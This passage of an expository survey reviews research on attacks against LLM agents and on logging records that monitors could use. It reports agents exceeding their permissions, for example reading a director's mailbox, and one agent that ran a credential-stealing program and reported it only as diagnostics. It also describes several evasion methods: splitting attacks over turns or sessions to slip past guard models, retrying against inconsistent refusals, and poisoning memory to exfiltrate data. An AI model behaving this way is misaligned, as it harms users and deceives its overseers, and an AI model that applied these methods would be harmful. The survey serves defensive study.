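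Every turn in MT-AgentRisk serves the attack, whereas many real attacks would also include turns that only do legitimate work. Ma and colleagues built ASEval by altering parts of harmless conversations. Wang and colleagues tested their monitor, DART, on both benchmarks and put the share of context segments that carry the attack at 100% in MT-AgentRisk and about 26% in ASEval.

Of the 1,512 attack cases in the ASEval test suite, 48.5% place the attack in one user message, 30.7% place it in one file or tool result, and 20.8% spread it over several turns. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model execute commands, edit files and keep memories between sessions. Each case starts in a fresh environment, and the agent keeps the conversation history until the case ends. The judge model counts an attack as successful only if the trajectory shows that the agent carried out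 or facilitated the harmful behaviour, so an agent that refuses in words but still makes the harmful call fails the case.

Ma and colleagues ran every case three times on each of eleven models. Attacks over several turns succeeded at least once in 51.3% of cases, compared with 40.9% for attacks in one user message and 13.6% for those in one file or tool result. They conclude that splitting an attack makes it harder to catch. The results suggest this but don't establish it, because the three groups also use different techniques. The single-message attacks include well-known ones, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, that developers have trained many models to resist.

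The same agent often behaved differently from one run to the next. Among attacks designed specifically for agents, 47.4% succeeded in at least one of three runs but only 21.8% succeeded in all three, so retrying helps an attacker.

In one of the multi-turn cases, a user supplies parts of a program on turns 2 to 4 and describes each as routine operations work. On turn 5, the user asks the agent to run the finished program, which collects credentials and sends them to an outside server. Ten of the eleven agents ran it, and one of them reported only that it had submitted diagnostics. The agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the program's purpose on turn 5 and refused, so the context by then contained enough information to prevent the harm.

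### Steps in separate sessions

An attacker can also withhold that information. In the accounts-payable case, one session might update a supplier list in a shared folder, another might copy the list into the payment system, and a third might pay the invoices that are due. If each session starts with an empty conversation, the agent that makes the payment never reads the request that changed the account number.

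Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built DECOMPBENCH to test this situation. They wrote 101 templates for harmful tasks by hand. Each template is a graph whose nodes are steps and whose links show which steps need the results of others. They filled in the templates with actions available in a simulated company, such as querying a database or posting a message, to produce 253 tasks. Nearly half of the tasks involve audit tampering or financial crime.

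Another model then divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The researchers showed the subtasks one at a time to three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks harmless.

The researchers clear the conversation history after every subtask, as if each came from a different account. Only changes to the environment, such as a new file or an altered database row, connect one subtask to the next. An attack counts as a success only if it passes every checkpoint for the task. Most checkpoints are automatic rules that check, for example, whether a particular row now exists, and a judge model assesses the rest.

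The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent refused and the percentage in which the attack succeeded, first for the whole task in one prompt and then for the separate subtasks. Refusing any subtask counts as a refusal.

| Model | Refused: whole / split | Succeeded: whole / split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 / 14.6 | 0 / 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 / 16.6 | 0 / 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 / 9.1 | 0 / 64.4 |
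| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 / 6.2 | 0 / 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 / 5.5 | 2.8 / 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 / 5.7 | 0 / 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 / 1.8 | 15.7 / 32.0 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused more of the split tasks than the older models from the same developers, but still fewer than one in five. They also succeeded less often, mainly because of mistakes, since safety refusals account for only about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's failures on split tasks and a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kothamasu and colleagues read the trajectories and attribute the newer models' failures to overthinking. The larger models had only one run each, so small differences between them are unreliable.

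Refusals fell much more on DECOMPBENCH than the same researchers found on the MT-AgentRisk benchmark. There, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 54.5% of the single-message tasks and 19.5% of the multi-turn versions, and the attack success rate rose from 31.8% to 44.7%. DECOMPBENCH starts with tasks that agents more readily recognise as harmful and splits them into steps that look more innocent, so refusals have more room to fall.

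These agents start each subtask without any conversation, so they haven't lost their caution through persuasion or a long exchange. They lack the information that would make the request look wrong. Training an agent to reason more carefully about its context would therefore help less here than in the STAC cases, where the context contains the earlier steps.

The same limit applies to a monitor that sees one session at a time, so it needs to connect sessions by user or by the files and records they use. Kothamasu and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to keep each user's recent requests and check them together, but point out that an attacker could use several accounts or send different subtasks to different models. If the operator logged all changes to the shared files and records, following those changes would still connect the accounts, but it would not reveal work done on systems the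 operator doesn't control.

Real attackers have split harmful work into smaller tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage campaign that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By their account, the attackers broke the operation into phases and subtasks and spread these over multiple interactions. Li, He and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that attackers deliberately make such tasks small and innocent-looking. We can't tell from this case how often the technique succeeds.

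### How early a monitor could notice

The benchmarks differ in when the evidence of harm becomes available, and this limits how much lead time any monitor could achieve on them.

| Benchmark | Where the harm lies | Conversation history | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-AgentRisk | Every turn advances the attack | Presumably kept | A judge model decides that the agent completed the harmful task |
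| STAC | Only the last tool call is harmful | Kept, but the earlier turns are invented | A judge model rates progress towards the last call |
| ASEval | Some segments, among many harmless ones | Kept until the case ends | A judge model finds the intended harm in the agent's behaviour |
| DECOMPBENCH | The combination of subtasks | Cleared after each subtask | The attack passes every checkpoint |

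On MT-AgentRisk, an alarm on the opening turn could be justified, because that turn is already part of the attack. In the STAC example, an alarm when the agent compresses the document would be correct only by luck. Many people compress files and delete duplicates, so a monitor that flagged these steps every time would raise many false alarms. The evidence becomes strong only when the user asks the agent to delete all archives. The monitor then has to connect that request with the earlier steps before the agent deletes the archives.

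A monitor that gives several turns' warning on MT-AgentRisk may therefore give none on STAC, even if it works equally well on both. For attacks like those in STAC, an operator must be able to hold a tool call while a monitor checks it. In the accounts-payable case, the agent's agreement on turn 3 can give an earlier warning. If the attacker instead asks the agent to correct a typo and later to pay the invoices due, the change of account number may be the only early evidence.

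The success rates of the four benchmarks are not comparable, because the benchmarks use different numbers of attempts and different criteria for success. Li, He and colleagues did compare their method with that of MT-AgentRisk on 390 shared cases, and found success rates of 95.1% for theirs and 53.2% for MT-AgentRisk's. They attribute the difference to checking that every tool call works and keeping each earlier step harmless. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because they developed one of the two methods.

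### Useful access taken without permission

A clerk might ask the accounts-payable agent whether an invoice is due. The agent finds the payment terms in the supplier's contract, and the contract record mentions that the finance director recently discussed these terms by email. The agent then searches the director's mailbox to give a fuller answer. Nobody has deceived the agent, and its answer may be correct, but a question about a due date doesn't justify reading the director's email.

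Cao and colleagues created the Authorization Drift Benchmark to test how agents handle such opportunities. They describe an agent's permissions as a boundary:

$$B = (D, T, S, H)$$

Here $D$ is the data the agent may access, $T$ the tools it may use, $S$ the scope of the task and $H$ the period in which it may act. For each action $a_i$, an indicator $\varphi(a_i, B)$ is 1 if the action crosses the boundary and 0 if it doesn't. Authorization drift occurs when the indicator is 1 for at least one action in a trajectory and the agent crossed the boundary in pursuit of its task, without an attacker's instructions.

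Searching the director's mailbox crosses the data boundary. The agent would cross the tool boundary if it used the payment tool to answer the question, and the scope boundary if it also renegotiated the terms with the supplier. It would cross the time boundary if it set itself a reminder to check the account every week.

The benchmark has 648 samples in seven domains. Each sample contains a permitted way to complete the task, which takes some effort, and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no permission to use. The temptation comes from information in the results of permitted tool calls, not from commands, like the remark about the finance director's email.

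The researchers evaluated 25,207 trajectories from 13 models. They detected drift with a rule that checks each tool call against the sample's list of forbidden calls, and used a judge model to assess task completion. Models that completed more than 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 92.3% of the tasks but drifted in 57.1% of its runs, and completed the task without crossing a boundary in only 39.9%.

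Cao and colleagues conclude that drift increases with capability, by which they mean success on these tasks. Success doesn't depend closely on a model's size, and the group with high success and high drift includes a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 26.9% of the tasks and so had fewer chances to exceed its permissions.

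Most of the drift seemed avoidable to the researchers. On 86.18% of the tasks they analysed, at least one of eight models completed the task at least once without drifting. But when people checked 20 of the samples, they judged the permitted route workable in only 70%, so some of the drift may have come from tasks that an agent could hardly complete within its limits.

The researchers caution that the benchmark is a stress test and does not estimate how common drift is in ordinary use. They kept a sample only if at least two of eight trial runs took an unauthorised shortcut, or if it passed a later human review. This selects for situations in which agents tend to drift. The trial runs used two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the final test, Qwen had the highest drift rate of any model, at 60.5%, though the selection may have inflated this figure. Llama drifted in 16.8% of runs.

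Collecting too much data early in a run was the most common form of drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its data limits in 54.2% of samples and each of the other three limits in 16% to 20%. The harmful action a monitor needs to catch may therefore be one of the agent's first. It may also be just a search, which many operators would allow without approval because it changes nothing.

Checking for drift is easy in the benchmark because the researchers list the forbidden calls for each task. A company can block tools that its agent never needs, but the accounts-payable agent needs to search mailboxes. Whether a search is acceptable depends on the clerk's question, so a monitor would have to compare each search with the question that led to it.

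## Manipulation that persists through memory and summaries

On turn 4 of the accounts-payable example, the agent saves the false treasury procedure as a note. If it retrieves that note a month later, when an honest clerk asks it to pay an urgent invoice, it may skip the call-back check again, even with no attacker in the conversation. The messages from turns 2 and 3 are no longer in its context, so neither the agent nor a monitor that reads only the current session can detect that the procedure's only source was one person's claim.

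An injected instruction works only while it is in the context, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* points out that an attacker who uses memory needs only one successful write.

### How memories form and return

Two formulas, slightly adapted from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describe the cycle:

$$m_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad\qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

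Before session $t$, the retrieval function $\rho$ picks entries $m_t$ from the memory $M_{t-1}$ that seem relevant to the request $x_t$, and the harness adds them to the context. After the session, the update function $U$ updates the memory based on the trajectory $\tau_t$. Because the retrieved entries influence that trajectory, one false entry can lead to others. For example, if a false entry leads the agent to pay an urgent invoice without a call-back, the agent might save a record that it did so and nothing went wrong.

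*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* distinguishes four ways in which agents write to memory. The last column applies them to the invented case.

| What starts the write | What determines the content | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction | The instruction itself | Someone asks the agent to save the exception |
| Material that seems to fit a standing policy, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement | The agent reads about the exception in an email and saves it |
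| The context window fills up or the session ends | The summarisation prompt and the model | A summary lists the exception among the payment rules |
| A completed task looks reusable | The model's judgement | The agent saves a payment procedure that has no call-back step |

A false procedure can do more damage than a false fact, because the agent carries out its steps directly. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. Paying without a call-back to confirm the request produces no error message, so each use would reinforce the false procedure.

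### How a claim loses its source

On turn 2, the context shows that the treasury procedure comes from a user's message. The agent's note from turn 4 may record only that urgent invoices can skip the call-back check, without the source. The harness later inserts that note into a prompt alongside the agent's other notes, some of which record real company policy, and the agent then treats the claim as part of its own knowledge.

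*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* traces this loss partly to models' difficulty telling sources apart. Saving policies are also often vague, and once the model decides to save an entry, most systems store it without checking it.

Memory software can also remove the context of what someone said. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user mention personal preferences in conversation and ran three widely used memory frameworks to select what to store. The frameworks often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction.

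An attacker's text can persist even when an agent rewrites incoming text before storing it in memory. *MemPoison* (2026) designs an attack that survives this step by using names, which tend to be kept word for word. The paper notes that earlier attack studies ignored rewriting and assumed that agents store text as it arrives.

Summarising can remove a claim's source within a single session. If the harness summarises the history after turn 4 (engineers call this compaction), the agent starts turn 5 with a summary that may list the exception next to genuine payment terms. It no longer has the messages that would show where the exception came from. Typical summarisation prompts don't include an instruction to separate trusted from untrusted sources. The model also tends to treat repeated claims as important, so a false claim repeated across several documents is more likely to appear in the summary.

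Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack of this kind in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The target was an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. According to Unit 42, the attack has these steps:

1. The attacker tricks a user into having the agent open a malicious web page or document.
2. Text on the page manipulates the model's summary of the session, so that the summary contains the attacker's instructions.
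3. The system stores the summary in the agent's memory.
4. In later sessions, the harness adds the stored text to the prompt that guides the agent's actions, and the agent secretly sends the user's conversation history to the attacker.

Unit 42 stresses that this is a general prompt injection problem, not a vulnerability in the Bedrock platform. The website Automation Switch dates the article to October 2025 and reports that the test ran with Bedrock's optional safety filters disabled. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed with those filters on.

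### Why the signs appear late

A 2026 study in IEEE Access simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory to examine how such attacks develop over time. The attacks fall into four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering (a stored entry stays inactive until a certain request arrives) and slow drift (the agent's behaviour changes gradually). One of the researchers describes the work in an article in Stuff.

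Backdoor triggering and slow drift could evade checks on individual steps until their effects appear in later interactions. The article compares the agent's memory to an employee's notebook in which someone has secretly written that requests from a certain person are already approved. The note has no effect at first, and the employee may do several unrelated jobs normally before such a request arrives and the damage occurs. A check right after the note is written would show no bad behaviour, and a check at the end may show only an employee following an apparently valid note.

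In some attacks, the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack took effect. Suppose a monitor gives five successive sessions risk scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. A security team that started watching after the second session and stopped after the fourth would miss the attack.

The researchers conclude that tests should follow an agent over a whole series of interactions. This is sensible, but the article gives neither catch rates nor the step at which each family became detectable, so we can't calculate how much lead time a monitor would gain by following the whole series. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти*, a Russian news report on the study, adds that simulated attacks can't show how common the problem is in practice.

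### How often poisoning works

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong et al., March 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs no access to the memory store. The attacker only sends queries, as any user can, and gradually removes the telltale wording until an innocent-looking record remains. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the attack planted its record in more than 95% of attempts and achieved its final goal in more than 70%.

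These figures may be too high for agents in normal use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested memory poisoning on agents that work with electronic health records. The attack succeeded much less often when the memory already contained legitimate entries, probably because they compete with the false ones for retrieval. An agent that retrieves the five closest entries will retrieve the false ones if its memory holds little else, but it may not if it has hundreds of legitimate entries on the same subject. If so, a newly installed agent would be at greater risk than one that has worked for a year.

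*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports an average attack success rate of 50.46% for two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Its attacker can't send messages as the user and must rely on outside material such as web pages and emails. An attack counts as successful if the attacker's content, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in memory, so this figure isn't comparable with MINJA's 70%. Agents that wrote to memory and retrieved from it more readily were easier to exploit.

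A stored false claim doesn't always change the agent's answer. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that learned to plant credible memories and get them retrieved. The target agent could look up the true value with a tool, and it frequently gave that value even with the false memory in its context. This is a Stanford student project, but it suggests letting the agent check important facts at their source. In the accounts-payable case, the agent would need an official list of payment procedures that it can read and users can't change.

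### Harmless memories that change a tool call

Stored text can also distort an agent's actions when it is true and nobody means any harm. Dabas and colleagues tested whether irrelevant personal preferences influence professional tool calls. In one example, an agent that remembers the user likes to skim novels has to merge a large product catalogue and choose between quick and comprehensive validation.

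Their benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare and finance. The memories express one of five traits: impatience, thrift, love of simplicity, tolerance of risk, or a preference for acting without supervision. For each scenario, the researchers listed the critical settings of the tool and ran the agent with no memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. Tool-drift is the difference between the rate with biased memories, $r_b$, and the rate with neutral ones, $r_n$:

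$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

If biased memories worsen two of four critical settings and neutral memories worsen none, the drift is 0.5. Across eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. Because the neutral condition also included memories, their mere presence can't explain the higher rate with biased ones.

The figures are a worst case. The researchers refined each scenario over four attempts to get as much drift as possible from GPT-5.2, and the memories sometimes shared words with the tool's settings. When they replaced each scenario's memories with ones written for another scenario, drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. More than half of GPT-5.4's drift therefore depended on memories tailored to the task.

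The researchers also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 whose settings such memories might affect. They tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools in an isolated copy and caused drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a private code project public even though it contained material covered by health-privacy rules.

To find out why this happens, they examined Llama 3.3 70B's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Biased memories shifted these activations in the same direction as explicit instructions, such as an instruction to be thrifty. Pushing the activations the other way restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 drifted calls. In this model, at least, a story about the user's private life seems to work partly like an instruction.

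These memories are hard to detect because they contain neither false statements nor commands. Most searches for malicious text would miss a stored remark that the accounts-payable clerk hates delays, for example. Dabas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could plant such memories. *Hidden in Memory* studies one method, in which a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store an invented memory about its user.

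### Checks before the agent saves a memory

Forcepoint, a security company, proposes that agents store each memory with its source, the type of source and whether a user has confirmed it. As TechRadar describes the scheme, each memory also gets a risk score. Phrases meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", raise the score, as do vendors or contacts that haven't appeared before. Payment instructions and bank details get extra weight whatever their source. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one until the user confirms it.

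The note about the treasury procedure would probably score high, since it concerns payments and comes from an unverified message. The contradiction check might not catch it, because the attacker presents the procedure as an exception to the call-back rule. User confirmation would fail, since the attacker is the user and would say yes. Requests to confirm payment rules have to go to someone else, such as the head of the treasury department.

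Source labels are the most useful part of this proposal, because the other checks depend on them. But the labels must be kept when the agent rewrites the text. If the agent summarises ten messages into one note, the note should carry the label of the least trusted message, or the summary will again hide the source. Forcepoint's scheme is a vendor's proposal, and TechRadar reports no test of how many attacks it stops.

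*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) presents AM-Sentry, which uses a policy to limit what an agent saves to memory and screens what it retrieves. The paper reports that AM-Sentry greatly reduces the success of an attack called GhostWriter while keeping the agent useful. However, an attacker who knows the policy could write memories that it allows.

A check before saving can also miss entries that look harmless one at a time but become harmful when the agent retrieves them together. Another paper called *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) describes this as a structural blind spot. For example, one note might say that urgent invoices follow the treasury procedure, and another that the treasury procedure has no call-back step. Each could pass the check on its own.

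*AI Agent Memory Poisoning* (December 2026), from the consulting firm Convective, recommends that summaries and memory files carry only facts, and that the harness reload the real instructions after every compaction. In the accounts-payable case, the agent could then remember that a user mentioned an exception, but the payment rules would come only from the company's own file. This takes little work and addresses the false procedure directly. However, it is untested advice from a vendor, and it wouldn't stop a false account number, which would be stored as a fact. In MemDrift, personal memories that contained no rules about the task still changed the agent's settings, which suggests another gap.

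An attacker can exploit the memory of a defence that learns from experience. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes new security rules after observing harmful trajectories. The attacker lets the defence observe a real attack, and the defence responds with a rule that blocks the attack but also keeps the agent from doing legitimate work.

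### Checks when a memory returns

At retrieval, the agent's upcoming task is known, so the system can check whether a memory is relevant to it. In one of two methods they tried for this, Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to classify each memory and ignore the irrelevant ones. This cut its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its rate of 0.07 with neutral memories.

They then used a smaller model to remove irrelevant memories before the agent saw them. It removed every biased memory in MemDrift, where personal and professional matters are easy to separate. On 50 harder cases, it let through 10.3% of the irrelevant memories and kept only 61.0% of the relevant ones, so an operator would lose much of the benefit of memory. The filter also checks only for relevance, so it could let through the false treasury procedure, which is highly relevant to an urgent invoice.

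Expiry dates limit how long a false memory can do damage. The study of health-record agents includes a version of this, in which older entries gradually lose weight. But an agent can renew a false memory by retrieving it, acting on it and saving the result. If the agent uses the false procedure in March and saves a record of the payment, the record is dated March even if the original note is from January. To prevent this, the new entry would have to inherit the old one's date as well as its source.

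Another approach is to check the order of tool calls. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks that make an agent email data to an address planted in its memory. The agent has to recall the address before it can send the email, and sessions without data theft rarely contain a recall followed by an email. The method depends on recall being a visible tool call, so it wouldn't work where the harness inserts memories automatically. It would also raise constant false alarms for an accounts-payable agent that recalls payment terms before every legitimate payment.

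A more general test is to remove a memory, run the task again and see whether the action changes. If the accounts-payable agent makes the call-back check once the treasury note is gone, the note caused it to skip the check. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this takes $K$ reruns for $K$ retrieved memories, so an agent that retrieves 20 memories needs 20 extra runs before a payment. *DriftGuard* aims to measure each memory's contribution to drift while the agent is in use. Removing one memory at a time can also miss duplicates, because if two notes contain the same false exception, removing either one won't change the action.

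*MemAudit* (2026) runs causal tests after an incident and searches for entries that fit poorly with the rest of the memory. This is too late to stop the first payment but could prevent the next one. The operator then has to delete every copy of the false claim. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), a privacy study, found that deleting the original text was not enough because information survived in derived material such as summaries. Deleting that material too removed the most serious remnants.

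### Attacks outside research

Companies have already tried to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) found links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which can include an instruction to store something in memory. The companies behind these links wanted assistants to remember them as sources and recommend them. Microsoft observed attempts against several assistants and says their effectiveness varies by platform and has changed as protections have improved.

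More damaging uses seem to be rare so far. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, published in November 2026, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that most demonstrations come from security researchers and that attackers don't yet use the technique broadly. He recommends that a person approve irreversible actions such as payments, so that no single false memory can cause one. According to the same article, the effects may appear weeks or months after the original interaction. Some victims may therefore not have connected a bad decision with the false memory that caused it, and the known cases could understate the true number.

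## Recording the reasoning context with each action

To trace a wrong payment to its source, an operator needs a record that links the payment to the false memory behind it, and that memory to the message it came from. Few companies seem to keep such records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

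A more useful record stores the agent's reasoning context with each action. This context is what the agent had read and the reasoning it had written when it chose the action. A monitor can use the record during the session, and an investigator can use it afterwards.

### Why a log of tool calls is not enough

A log of tool calls for the accounts-payable example would look like this:

| Turn | Tool call |
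|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the supplier's payment terms |
| 2 | None |
| 3 | None |
| 4 | Save a note |
| 5 | Change the supplier's bank details, then pay the invoice |

The attacker changed the rule on turns 2 and 3, when the agent only wrote replies, so the log has no entries for those turns. If the log includes each action's arguments, it contains the text of the note from turn 4 but doesn't show who proposed the exception. Because the call-back check happens by phone, the entries for turn 5 look the same whether or not anyone made the call.

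Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for tool calls that have valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls without credentials because the valid credentials make them look legitimate. The problem gets worse when several agents share a job, since each may have a valid identity while the connection to the original request gets lost.

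A monitor that reads only this log has little information. It could flag every change of bank details made shortly before a payment, but it would also flag legitimate changes.

### What the record should contain

The harness is in the best position to write the record. It should write one for every model output, including replies that call no tool, because the agreement on turn 3 is one of those replies.

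Each record needs to include the job and limits that the operator originally set, and the request the agent is working on. Context drift is a departure from these, so a monitor can't measure it without them. The harness should copy the limits from the operator's files, since the agent's description of its task may already have drifted.

The record also needs the text and source of each context segment that has arrived since the previous record. The source might be a named user, a web address or a saved note. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, storing only the new segments takes 40,000 tokens over 40 steps, compared with 820,000 for storing the whole context at each step. The harness can still rebuild the context at any step from an ordered list of segments. When the harness replaces the history with a summary, the record has to include the summary as a new segment and list the segments the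 summary replaced. A retrieved memory should keep the source label it had when the agent saved it.

The record should include the model's reasoning trace when the harness can access it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that a model provider's contract may prohibit customers from logging the trace. The trace also may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

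The record of the proposed action has to include its exact arguments, such as the account number in a payment. Agent Flight Recorder has separate fields for the call the model proposed and the call that ran. If the two differ, the investigator should look for the fault in the harness or the tool rather than the model.

The permission and policy decision consists of the rule that applied, its version and the verdict (allow, deny or refer to a person). When someone approves an action, Agent Flight Recorder also stores their identity and the approval prompt they saw. An investigator could then find out whether a misleading summary persuaded them to approve a bad payment. The harness should record denied calls too, because repeated denials can be an early sign that someone is probing the agent's limits.

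The result includes what the tool returned and what changed, such as the old and new account numbers. The record should also include the versions of the model, the system prompt and the tools. If an investigator reruns the session without the false note and the agent now asks for a call-back, the investigator needs those versions to tell whether removing the note or a model update caused the difference.

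Finally, each record should link to earlier ones. Surapani and colleagues describe PROV-DM, a standard vocabulary for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium. It has relations for recording that an activity used or generated a piece of data, and that one party acted on behalf of another. In the accounts-payable case, the save on turn 4 used the user's messages and generated the note.

### The record for turn 5

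The table shows a record that the harness could write on turn 5, before the agent changes the bank details. To keep the example short, each earlier turn has only one record, with the same number as the turn.

| Field | Record 5a |
|---|---|
| Original task | Handle supplier invoices. Change bank details only after a call-back. |
| New context segment | Chat message from user 27: the supplier has new bank details and an urgent invoice. Nobody has verified this. |
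| Earlier context | Company payment rules, segments from turns 1 to 4, saved note 1 |
| Reasoning trace | The invoice is urgent, so the treasury procedure applies and a call-back is unnecessary. |
| Proposed action | Change supplier 118's account from one ending in 0917 to one ending in 4402 |
| Policy decision | Allowed: this agent may use the tool. No rule checked for a call-back. |
| Result | None yet; record 5b will contain it |
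| Earlier records | Record 4 (note), record 3 (agreement), record 2 (first mention of the procedure) |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, tools and policy, each with a version number |

The reasoning trace relies on the treasury procedure, so an investigator would look for where that procedure came from. Saved note 1 describes it, and record 4 shows that the agent wrote the note at user 27's suggestion. In record 3, the agent agreed to the exception, also after a message from user 27. User 27 first mentioned the procedure in record 2, and no company document in the session supports it.

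The note, the agreement and the procedure therefore all lead back to the person requesting the payment. Before the harness runs the tool, a monitor could follow the same links and ask someone in the treasury department to confirm the procedure.

The links also help if the agent retrieves the note in a later session, because the record of the retrieval leads back to record 4.

The harness can't fill in all of these links automatically. It can record that the segments from turns 1 to 4 were in the context, but not which of them influenced the model. Listing every segment would be correct but wouldn't help much after 40 steps. The harness could prompt the model to cite the segments it relied on, although the model might cite the wrong ones. It could also search for the first appearance of an unusual phrase, such as "treasury procedure" in turn 2. Rerunning the task without a segment, as in the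 tests for false memories, checks that segment's influence more directly but is slower.

Surapani and colleagues discuss a system that builds a graph of these dependencies as each step runs. They note that such graphs become large and slow to query when an agent makes dozens of calls and searches thousands of documents. An operator could record full provenance for risky actions and a summary for the rest. Gradual manipulation makes this difficult, because the message on turn 2 looked harmless when it arrived. The operator would have to keep every segment with its source and limit only the detailed analysis of influence to risky actions.

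### Why the record comes before the action

If the harness writes the record after the action, a crash between the two can leave a payment with no record. An agent with wide access could also damage the log through the same action that the log should contain. Writing the record first avoids both problems and lets a monitor read it while the harness holds the tool call.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a logging framework that wraps each of the agent's functions in code that writes a start event, runs the function, and then writes a completion or error event. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a similar audit-trail pattern, a reusable design that adds log entries before an action, after it, and when it fails. The programmer defines the logging once and attaches it to every function that needs it, which reduces the risk of forgetting one.

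A start event without a completion event is useful evidence too. If the harness stops after sending a payment order, the investigator can use the start event to identify which payment to check with the bank.

The operator also has to decide what happens when logging fails. In AgentTrace, logging failures never block execution. This makes sense for finding bugs, where a missing entry does little harm, but it would let the accounts-payable agent pay an invoice without a record. For irreversible actions, the harness should wait for confirmation that the record was stored, although a broken log would then block legitimate payments too.

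Yu recommends running the audit step last, after the checks on identity, permissions and cost. If one of those checks rejects a call, the audit step might never run, which would leave the denied attempt out of the log. An operator who follows this order should make sure that the checks write their own log entries.

### How four proposals compare

AgentTrace sorts events into three groups that share the same identifiers. Operational events cover the agent's function calls, cognitive events cover prompts, outputs and reasoning, and contextual events cover access to outside systems such as websites and databases. Yu's audit-trail pattern is meant to record why an agent acted as well as what it did. Surapani and colleagues list log fields based on their review of 89 sources. Agent Flight Recorder has eight fields and adds protection against tampering.

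| Field | AgentTrace | Audit-trail pattern | Surapani's field list | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | In the stored prompts | Link to the request | Yes | No separate field |
| Context segments with sources | Stored prompts and data access | Not specified | Tool outputs and provenance links | Retrieved sources and tool outputs |
| Reasoning trace | Where available | Yes | Not listed | Deliberately omitted |
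| Action and arguments | Summary of the arguments | Yes | Yes, with sensitive values removed | Yes, as proposed and as run |
| Policy decision | Not listed | Not specified | Yes | Yes, with any human approval |
| Result | Summary | Entry after the action | Yes | Yes |
| Links to earlier records | Shared identifiers | Link to the request | Provenance and delegation | Hashes and delegation |
| Versions | Model | Not specified | Not listed | Agent, tools, packages and policy |

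The clearest disagreement is over whether to record the reasoning trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues omit it because its form varies between providers and model versions, and because storing it raises privacy, intellectual property and contractual concerns. Omitting it leaves a gap in detecting gradual manipulation, since the trace for turn 5 shows which exception the agent applied. But the context segments matter more, because an attacker works by changing them. The operator can also store them regardless of the provider's policy on reasoning traces.

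Agent Flight Recorder could also miss turns 2 and 3 of the accounts-payable case, as an ordinary tool log does. It records actions such as tool calls, approvals and delegated tasks, but not text replies. Its context field covers retrieved sources and tool outputs, and user messages are not listed. AgentTrace would capture both turns because it stores prompts and the model's outputs. However, it stores only a summary of a function's arguments, which might leave out the account number, and it has no field for the policy decision, so an operator would need to combine the two systems.

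There is little evidence that these designs work. AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as minimal but report no measurements or tests. Yu studied ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with about 135,000 lines of code, and found no structured audit trail in it. This shows a need for the pattern, but Yu built and tested only a different one, which limits how often an agent may call a tool. Yu's example code for the audit trail records only the time, session, action name and phase before an action, although the pattern also calls for parameters and reasoning. Surapani and colleagues reviewed existing work and did not build a logging system.

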